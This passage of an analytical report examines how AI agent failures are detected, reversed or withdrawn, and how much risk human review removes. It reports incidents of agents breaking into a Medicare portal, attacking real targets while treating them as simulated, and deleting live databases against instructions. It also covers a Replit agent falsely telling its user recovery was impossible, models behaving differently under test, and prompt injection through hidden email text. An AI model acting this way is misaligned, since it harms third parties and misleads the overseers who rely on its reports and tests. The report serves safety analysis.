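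The Auditor General found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld in the appeals that did go through, which was a strong sign of error. Appeals are normally a poor guide to the overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the later review of the computer's decisions found nearly the same rate. The records also indicate that officials should have known about the data fault more than a year before August 2015, within about the system's first ten months. The workers sued in 2015, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement seven years later.

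### Noticing a failure is different from reporting it

In Michigan the agency that caused the harm was slow to see it. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 went differently: the company responsible found out within two months, and the agency affected learned of it a month after that. An OpenAI agent, working on a research task about medical spending, broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timetable from documents tabled in parliament:

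| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
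| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |

Better detection could have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, and a monitor that raised an alarm during the run might have found it the same morning. For the next 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about the incident but had not yet told the agency. The message then sat in a general inbox for a day and a half and took about another week to reach senior officials.

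OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But the weakness was still there when staff tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it could have used it during those weeks. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and the response. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet calls the timeliness and method of the disclosure inadequate and asks the government to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty to report, as EconoTimes points out in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

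### The fault disables the means of noticing it

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges added to the confusion by giving conflicting readings. Williams and Yampolskiy use the case to warn about AI systems that explain their own failures. They argue that a system is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives misleading information.

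The shop would have this problem if its daily refund total came from the agent's own log. Suppose a software update makes the agent skip the log entry whenever the payment tool responds slowly. The agent then repeats some payments, and the log omits them. The total looks normal or even a little low. A bookkeeper working from the bank statement would find the discrepancy, because the bank's figures don't pass through the agent. Similarly, if staff had reviewed MiDAS's accusations using only the imported data, they would have lacked the same information the software lacked.

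Developers of AI agents now often have a second model monitor the first. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this monitor typically reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text that the agent writes while planning. The text is useful only if it describes the situation accurately. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In re-creations of the test, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepts such reasoning will treat the attack as a harmless exercise. The investigators suggest that this could make monitoring more difficult, but they don't show that it defeated a monitor.

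### How many cases does someone have to check?

If staff have checked many cases and found no failure, they might conclude that failures are very rare. How rare depends on the number of cases. Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of all cases, and each case is independent of the others. The probability that *n* checked cases contain no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

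(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and after 3,000 cases, 1 in 1,000. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 cases without finding a failure. A clerk who checks 200 refunds a day would need 150 working days. If the clerk finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and excluding the same rate takes about 47,000 cases in all.

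The formula assumes that the checker recognises every failure. A checker who recognises only half of them sees failures at half the true rate, so the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the number of cases needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000. Checking more cases will not reveal a failure that looks right to the checker. A later section covers experiments on how many errors people catch in practice.

The cases must also be a random sample of what the agent will handle. If one customer in a hundred writes in dialect, 30,000 random messages will include only about 300 from dialect writers. A test with no failures then rules out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 for customers overall, but only above 1 in 100 for dialect writers. An agent could fail 0.5 per cent of dialect writers, fifty times the overall limit, and still have a fair chance of passing. The analyst can avoid this by sampling the group separately,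 but must know in advance which group to worry about.

Incident records cannot replace such a sample. Pan and colleagues point out that companies rarely record exposure, meaning how many tasks or tool calls their systems have completed or how many hours they have run. Without that number, ten reported incidents could be ten failures in a thousand uses or in a billion.

### Why tests before release miss failures

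The same arithmetic applies to testing before release. If an agent fails once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 cases will find no failure about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can deliberately test difficult cases, such as odd wordings, corrupted data or hostile messages, to find faults that random testing would miss. But these tests don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the engineers chose the cases for their difficulty.

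Conditions after release also differ from those in the test. The first Epic model did worse at most other hospitals than at the three where Epic had measured it. Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the workflow. If the shop's supplier updates the language model every two months, the clerk will never complete 150 days of checking on a single version.

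Failures can also go undetected because recent models may recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and a larger test won't correct this. Thirty thousand test cases without a failure would then bound the failure rate only in situations that look like tests to the model.

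In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts. The post criticises the company for not estimating how strongly, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model may be more careful when it suspects a test, or it may do something harmful because it believes that nobody real is affected, as in the incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

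Monitoring during use, the natural fallback, is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Unchecked, hidden from this reviewer, or undetectable

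Most failures that go unnoticed could have been detected, and the right remedy depends on what prevented detection.

Many failures are merely unchecked, meaning that someone could read the evidence but nobody has. Examples include MiDAS, at least after officials had the appeal results, and a sepsis model at a hospital that never compared its scores with the diagnoses. Tools and records help most with this kind of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both their value and their limits. A misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and the models got into other organisations' systems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three incidents. In August, staff assembling material for the outside evaluator METR found a set of transcripts that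 the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. No team of people could have read that much, so the automated search is a real gain. But finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that it finds nearly all incidents. By the same reasoning as for the 3/*n* rule, a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, with the same misconfiguration, so a different sort of incident might be harder to find.

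Other failures go undetected because the reviewer lacks information that someone else has. A reader with no access to court records cannot tell that a quotation is invented, and a clerk who sees one refund at a time cannot see a pattern across four hundred, however quickly or carefully the clerk works. The solution is to give the reviewer the missing information, such as the original order next to the agent's summary, or to give the task to someone who already has it, who is sometimes the person affected. In Michigan, a notice that reached every accused worker, with the reasons for the accusation and a workable way to object, would have put each case before the person who knew most about it.

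A failure is undetectable in principle if no information available at the time would reveal it. For example, if a patient stays well after an alert and a course of antibiotics, no record of that patient will ever show whether the alert was right. A hospital can still find out how often such alerts are wrong by running the model for some months without showing anyone the scores, then comparing them with later diagnoses. Likewise, an employer could hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have rejected. Both methods measure the model's error rate, but a reviewer who has to approve or reject the next alert still can't know whether that alert is wrong.

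## When can an AI failure not be repaired?

Once a wrong refund has gone out, the shop may want to get the money back, repair the agent so that the mistake doesn't recur, or stop using it altogether. Each of these can be impossible while the others remain easy:

- *The effect is permanent.* If the agent emails the customer file to a stranger, the shop can correct the agent's settings and switch it off the same afternoon, but the stranger still has the addresses. Nobody can reverse a death either. A payment lies in between, because the bank may recall it or the recipient may return it.
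- *The defect stays in the model.* The shop may recover every euro that a fraudster tricked the agent into paying, and still run a model tomorrow that the same trick would fool.
- *The system stays in use.* A shop that no longer employs anyone to answer the mail can't easily switch the agent off. A developer who has published a model for download can't recall the copies.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

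OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains an early measurement. Operator was an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Before its release in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. The first column below lists them, and the other two consider what a user could do about each:

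| Mistake | What the user can still do | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| An email went to the wrong recipient | Ask the recipient to delete it | Whatever the recipient has already read |
| The agent removed email labels in bulk (twice) | Sort the messages again by hand | The time, and any sorting that nobody remembers |
| A reminder to take medication had the wrong date | Correct the date before the dose is due | A missed dose |
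| A food delivery order contained the wrong item | Cancel before the kitchen starts, or ask for a refund | The meal, and perhaps its price |

Only the email is strictly irreversible. The reminder takes seconds to correct, but a user who trusts it may not look at it until the dose is overdue. Most of these mistakes become difficult or impossible to correct after a deadline, so how reversible they are depends partly on how soon someone notices them. The sample was also small: with five such mistakes in 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent. The model is also nearly two years old.

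OpenAI's main safeguard was to have the model ask the user before it finalised a purchase, sent an email or took another action with outside effects. OpenAI reports that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it.

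The 92 per cent measures how often the model asked for confirmation, not how often users then spotted the mistake. Suppose all mistakes are equally costly and the model asks about wrong actions as often as about right ones. If users caught every mistake they were asked about, confirmations would remove 92 per cent of the risk. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to catch about 98 per cent, which is a lot to expect of someone doing their shopping. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at its 90 per cent figure.

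OpenAI barred Operator from buying or selling stocks and trained it to refuse other high-risk tasks, including banking transactions, rather than relying on confirmations for these tasks. In a test with artificial examples, the model refused 94 per cent of the tasks it should have refused.

Later reports from OpenAI give more detail on how often its agents ask users for confirmation before acting. When OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model in May 2025, the confirmation rate rose from 92 to 94 per cent, and the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, gives a rate of 91.0 per cent for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate for critical actions was higher, at 100 per cent for payments and changes to permissions and 99.9 per cent for high-stakes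 messages. By mid-2025, OpenAI's agents almost always asked before the tested actions that are hardest to reverse. None of these tests included a user who had to find the agent's mistake.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

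The 0.8 per cent can't be compared with the five in 100, because a tool call is a much smaller unit than one of OpenAI's tasks, and irreversible calls are not necessarily mistakes. Even a rate this low could affect many jobs. If an agent makes 100 calls in a job, and irreversible calls are spread evenly, about 55 per cent of jobs (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) contain at least one. Irreversible calls are surely not spread evenly, since nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and discard a change. But Claude judged each call by itself, so it would have rated a long series of small edits as reversible even if together they ruined something.

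### Deleted data that came back

Even the person affected can misjudge whether a loss is permanent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent said a rollback would not work.

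The agent was wrong that the database could not be recovered. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had declared all versions of the database destroyed, but that the rollback worked. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes. Accounts differ on whether Lemkin or Replit recovered the data, but they agree that it was recovered.

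The deletion was a severe failure, but Lemkin could undo it, although people often cite the case as an example of irreversible damage by an AI agent. The agent's false answer about recovery was a second failure. It might have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the records by hand while the old versions expired. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Anyone in his position should check the backup system directly, because an agent's account of what it has destroyed is as fallible as its other output.

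Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, among other changes. The agent may misread an instruction as easily as before, but it can't delete live data if it can reach only the development database.

A similar but more extensive deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. A coding agent ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it in a single call. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it could recover neither. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes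 company's entire database* explains that Railway had separate "disaster backups" at another site, meant for fires and hardware failures. Railway also extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice.

Restoring the data repaired most of the damage, but PocketOS and its customers still went through about 30 hours of disruption. The recovery could not undo that disruption for a rental firm that had been unable to find its bookings on a Saturday.

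In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Cross also describes a coding agent that, in September, deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. At more than 450 files a second, a person watching the screen could at best have saved some of them.

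A copy outside the agent's reach decided the outcome for PocketOS and Baude. Backups that the agent can delete with the same access token add little protection, and a backup that nobody has ever restored from may not work. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge* in October 2026, and its backup had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's report, in which anonymous sources blamed an AI agent. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error, so the case is weak evidence about AI. Without a working backup, the editors have to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

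### A defect that nobody can fully remove

Replit could keep its agent away from live data without changing the model. Removing a defect from the model itself can be much harder. The best-known example is prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text redirects an agent. A customer might email a shop about a broken lamp and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the last hundred orders to an outside address. A clerk would see only the complaint, but an AI agent reading the email would also process the hidden instruction and might follow it.

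TWiT.tv's *Can AI Ever Be Secure?* (2026), a summary of a podcast on computer security, traces the weakness to the way language models take in text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page all enter the model as one sequence. Labels mark where each piece comes from, but the model has only learned to respect them, and no fixed rule makes it do so. Databases had a related problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, but programmers could solve it by sending commands and data separately. That solution doesn't carry over easily, because the refund agent is supposed to act on what customers write. It has to treat "please refund my lamp" as a request and "please forward the last hundred orders" as an attack, although both arrive in the same email and the same language.

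As of December 2026, nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. McNeil has an interest in leaving responsibility with the banks that buy such agents, but the admission is also awkward for a vendor.

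Developers have made the attack less likely to succeed. In January 2025 Operator was still susceptible in 23 per cent of 31 test scenarios, which OpenAI had picked because earlier versions had failed them. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 per cent robust against indirect injection, which reaches the model through outside content such as emails. The figure was 99.99 per cent for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The 2025 and 2026 tests differ, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

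If 97.13 per cent means that 2.87 per cent of attacks get through, an attacker succeeds about once in 35 attempts. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 emails, and a chance of about 95 per cent after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that failed once will probably fail again, so an attacker who keeps resending it will do worse than this. But an attacker who finds a text that works can probably reuse it, including at every other shop that uses the same model.

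Developers usually repair a learned defect by training the model on examples of it, but with prompt injection this can make the defect worse. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain mostly variants of a single one, so its size is a poor measure of how many different attacks the model has learned to resist.

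A fix may still be possible, since a different design might separate instructions from data. TWiT.tv calls such failures inevitable, but that follows at most for current models. Until a design that separates the two exists, anyone who uses an agent to read outside text has to assume that some attacks will succeed, and ask what a successful one could do.

Whether a failure of the refund agent can be repaired depends on the agent's tools. If an attacker can only trigger refunds of up to €50, and the shop holds them for a day, staff can prevent or recover most of the losses. If the agent can also read the whole customer file and send email, the same attack leads to a permanent leak. Cross cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. In a case like that, an approval step would have helped only if it applied to the route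 by which the data left.

### When a system cannot be withdrawn

If neither the effects nor the defect can be repaired, taking the system out of use can still limit the total harm. Who can do this depends first on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did when it switched Operator to a newer model in May 2025, though it kept the older model in the version that outside developers build on. A developer that has published the model's files for download can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the defect will keep the old one.

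Dependence can keep a faulty system running just as effectively, and it tends to grow without anyone deciding on it. In its first month, the shop's agent works alongside three clerks who could answer all the mail themselves. Two years later the shop has one clerk, four times as many messages, and nobody who remembers how to process a return by hand. The off switch still works, but using it in December would leave thousands of customers without an answer. A manager might have judged correctly in the first month that the shop could withdraw the agent at any time, but that stopped being true and nobody checked again. The shop could check by running without the agent for one day every few months, which costs some money but shows what would break.

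AI providers can find it hard to judge how disruptive withdrawing a model would be. Anthropic notes that it has limited visibility into the systems its customers build on its models. It therefore can't readily tell whether a withdrawal would inconvenience a programmer or stop a hospital's appointment system.

Stopping a system late also leaves the earlier effects in place, as the workers whom Michigan's software had wrongly accused of fraud found out.

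### What is being able to undo worth?

A standard cost-benefit calculation weights each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this can go wrong when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They considered land use, where a society that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but one that builds on it can't get the valley back if it turns out to be worth more than the buildings. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

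The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system earns 10 (say, in thousands of euros) in the first period. In the second, it either earns another 10, with probability 0.8, or does harm worth 60, with probability 0.2. The owner knows which will happen by the end of the first period.

| Choice | First period | Second period, if safe (0.8) | Second period, if harmful (0.2) | Expected total |
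|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run it now, with a way to switch it off in time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 8 + 0 = 18 |
| Run it now, with no way to stop it | 10 | 10 | −60 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Wait, learn, and run it only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 8 + 0 = 8 |

With a working off switch, the owner should start at once, because the expected return is 18, compared with 8 for waiting. Without one, starting at once returns only 6, so waiting is better. An owner who only asks whether the system is profitable on average will miss the benefit of waiting, since 6 is still more than the zero earned by never running it. Waiting gives up the 10 from the first period but avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the possible harm were 40 instead of 60, the expected harm would be 8, and starting at once would be better even without a switch.

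The result holds even if the owner isn't afraid of risk. All three totals are plain averages, so a large company that can easily absorb a loss of 60 should also wait. In the table, the best choice yields 8 without an off switch and 18 with one, so the owner should pay up to 10 for the switch.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of the value of waiting, the quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value. The quasi-option value is what learning adds once the owner has decided to wait. Without new information, running the system in the second period would yield an average of 8 − 12 = −4, so the owner would leave it off and get 0. Learning raises this to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone, here 8 − 6 = 2. Someone deciding whether to delay a release needs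 the Dixit–Pindyck value, because the quasi-option value leaves out what is lost by delaying.

The argument for waiting fails if the owner learns nothing by waiting. Many faults appear only in use, as with the sepsis model that performed badly at hospitals where nobody had tested it. In the example, an owner who can learn only by running the system gets 0 from waiting and 6 from starting, so starting is better.

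A small trial is often better than running the system fully or not at all, the only two choices in the example. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose any level in between. Suppose the owner first runs the system at a tenth of its full size, and the earnings and the harm shrink in proportion. The expected total is then 1 + 8 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, which is nearly as good as waiting and learning for free, and better than starting at full size.

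But harm doesn't always shrink with the size of the trial. An agent that answers only a tenth of the mail can still leak the entire customer file if it has access. With the full harm of 60, the trial is worth 1 + 8 − 12 = −3, and the owner would do better to do nothing. To keep the potential harm of a trial small, the shop has to limit what the agent can reach as well as how many messages it handles.

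Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the system is a sepsis alarm that works, some patients it would have saved will die during the delay. Those deaths count as part of what the owner gives up in the first period, and they can outweigh the value of learning. Irreversibility favours delay only when the possible harm from acting is larger or harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

The off switch in the example always works, whereas a person watching an AI system may notice a failure too late. If the switch works with probability *q*, running the system now is worth 18 − 12 × (1 − *q*). This exceeds the 8 from waiting when *q* is above one in six, so running the system now is better even with a poor overseer. If the possible harm is 600 instead of 60, the 12 becomes 120, and *q* must exceed 11 in 12, or about 92 per cent.

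## How much risk can a human check remove?

The value of an off switch depends on how often the person holding it acts in time. The same is true of a person who reviews each action before it takes effect, and many companies rely on such reviews when they use agents that often fail. Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may suffice if a person reviews, edits and approves an agent's output, because a bad suggestion is then merely annoying. They credit this arrangement with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants. Where nobody reviews the output, they call reliability a "hard prerequisite". An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

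This is plausible, but it leaves open how much unreliability a reviewer can make up for. That depends on how often the agent fails and how many of those failures the reviewer catches.

### How reliable are the agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). One, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings much as the shop's agent does. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. The other, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time.

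They calculated twelve metrics: four for consistency, three each for robustness and predictability, and two for how often and how badly an agent broke rules such as charging the correct amount. One of the consistency metrics shows why a reviewer needs to know more than an agent's accuracy. An agent's score on a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 60 per cent accurate. One fails on the same 40 per cent of tasks every time and scores 1, so a clerk can learn which requests to watch. The other succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task and scores 0.04, so it could fail on any request.

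Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Consistency stayed low. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' ratings did. But on GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at rating their successes higher than their failures, and some of the latest were worse. A reviewer would need ratings that separate the two to know which outputs deserve a closer look.

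The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and an AI model judged the rule violations. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but developers have since released stronger ones, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, which may well have lower failure rates. The calculation below therefore works for any failure rate.

### Calculating the residual risk

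Four quantities determine how much harm remains after a human check:

- *p* is the probability that the agent fails on a given action.
- *L* is the loss if nobody stops the failure.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of failures that the checker notices and blocks.
- *r* is the share of the harm that a catch still prevents.

If the checker misses a failure, which happens with probability 1 − *d*, the whole loss *L* occurs. If the checker catches it, a loss of (1 − *r*) × *L* still occurs. The expected loss per action is therefore

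residual risk = *p* × [(1 − *d*) × *L* + *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L*] = *p* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

Suppose the refund agent overpays by €80 in one case out of 100. Without a check, this costs the shop an average of 80 cents per refund. If a clerk catches 90 per cent of the overpayments before the money leaves, *r* is 1 and the cost falls to 8 cents. If the same clerk checks refunds after payment, and the shop can recover only 60 per cent of each overpayment caught, *d* × *r* is 0.54 and the cost is about 37 cents. Even a clerk who caught every overpayment after payment could only reduce the cost to 32 cents.

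The check cuts the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − *d* × *r*). The table shows what this requires for an agent that fails once in 100 actions, assuming that every catch prevents all the harm. The last column uses the rule from the section on undetected failures to give the number of failures the clerk would have to catch in a row before the shop could be 95 per cent confident of the catch rate.

| Target for harmful failures | Risk divided by | Catch rate needed | Failures to catch in a row |
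|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

With 1,000 refunds a day, the agent produces about ten failures a day, so the shop could confirm a catch rate of 90 per cent within three days. Confirming 99.99 per cent would take 3,000 working days, or more than twelve years. The shop could speed this up by planting false refunds, but only if they are as hard to spot as the agent's own failures.

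The formula also shows how much reliability a human check can replace. A check with *d* × *r* = 0.9 reduces risk as much, on average, as replacing the agent with one that fails a tenth as often. Halving the agent's failure rate halves the residual risk whoever does the checking. To halve it by improving the check instead, the shop would have to raise the catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent. Halving it again would require 97.5 per cent, and each step is harder than the one before.

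These are averages, so they have the weakness discussed earlier. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that would bankrupt the shop, a clerk who catches 90 per cent of such mistakes reduces the yearly chance of bankruptcy to 0.1 per cent, but a mistake the clerk misses would still bankrupt the shop.

### What the check costs

At 30 seconds each, 1,000 actions take 8.3 hours to review, which is a full working day without a break. If the agent's workload grows tenfold, the shop needs nine more full-time reviewers or has to cut each review to three seconds. Reviewing a random tenth of the cases limits the catch rate to 10 per cent. An analyst can use such a sample to estimate how often the agent fails, but the review stops few of the failures. Instead of sampling at random, the shop could choose which cases a person sees, as a later section discusses.

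Clerks also stop correct refunds. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, which the formula leaves out. On an ordinary day, the agent's ten failures would cost the shop €800, and a clerk who catches nine of them saves €720. At €25 an hour, the clerk's time costs about €208. If the clerk also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the 990 correct refunds, or about 20, and each refusal costs €30 in complaints and lost business, the shop loses another €600. The check then loses the shop €88 a day overall.

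A better agent makes the check less worthwhile. If the agent fails once in 1,000 refunds, the clerk prevents an average loss of €72 a day, which is less than the clerk's wages alone. If each failure cost €10,000, the same clerk would prevent an average loss of €9,000 a day. So as agents improve, routine review of small mistakes stops paying for itself long before review of severe ones does. But a 90 per cent catch rate may be too low for severe failures.

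### When does a check deserve credit?

A catch rate applies to a particular person in a particular job, so a shop can't assume one just because somebody clicks "approve". The conditions for oversight set out earlier have to hold, and industries with dangerous plants have turned similar conditions into practical requirements. The last column of the table draws on two British guides, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and *Control systems* from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

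| Condition | For the shop's clerk | For operators of dangerous plants |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The order and the policy appear beside the proposed refund | Alarms are unambiguous and stay on view, and operators can see whether their action worked |
| Authority | The clerk can refuse a refund without asking a manager | Operators can start a safety system before it starts by itself |
| Time | The payment waits until the clerk has read the case | There is a margin beyond the time needed to detect, diagnose and plan, and someone has verified the workload |
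| Skill | The clerk knows the policy and practises on rare errors | The response is simple and written down, and operators train for it regularly |
| Independence | The clerk doesn't rely on the agent's summary | The alarm system is separate from the system that runs the process |

A gap in information, authority, time or skill limits the share of failures a human check can catch, however good the other three are. Suppose each is adequate in 95 per cent of cases, and the gaps occur independently. All four are then adequate in only about 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴), so a clerk who never made a mistake under good conditions would still miss roughly a fifth of the failures.

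Authority is easy to overlook because an organisation can grant it on paper without granting it in practice. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no real means of doing so. For example, if a manager reverses every refund a clerk refuses, the shop can blame the clerk for wrong refunds but still makes as many as it would without the check.

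### When the same cases are hard for both

A lack of independence between the agent's errors and the clerk's does the most damage, because the shop may not notice it. Suppose that out of 10,000 refunds, 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard, perhaps because the customer has combined several orders, a discount and a partial return. The agent and the clerk both fail mainly on the hard ones.

| | Easy refunds | Hard refunds | All refunds |
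|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's failures | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| Clerk's catch rate | 99% | 40% | 45% |
| Failures that get through | 0.1 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

A manager who tests the clerk by planting errors in randomly chosen refunds will measure a catch rate of 93 per cent, because nine in ten of the planted errors are in easy cases. The agent's own errors are mostly in hard cases, and the clerk catches only 45 per cent of them. Of every 100 errors the agent makes, the manager expects about seven to get through, but 55 do. The check therefore removes less than half the risk, although the manager's test suggested it would reduce the risk by a factor of 14.

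In general, if case *i* has a failure probability *pᵢ* and a catch rate *dᵢ*, the catch rate that counts in the formula is

*d* = average of *dᵢ* + covariance(*pᵢ*, *dᵢ*) / average of *pᵢ*

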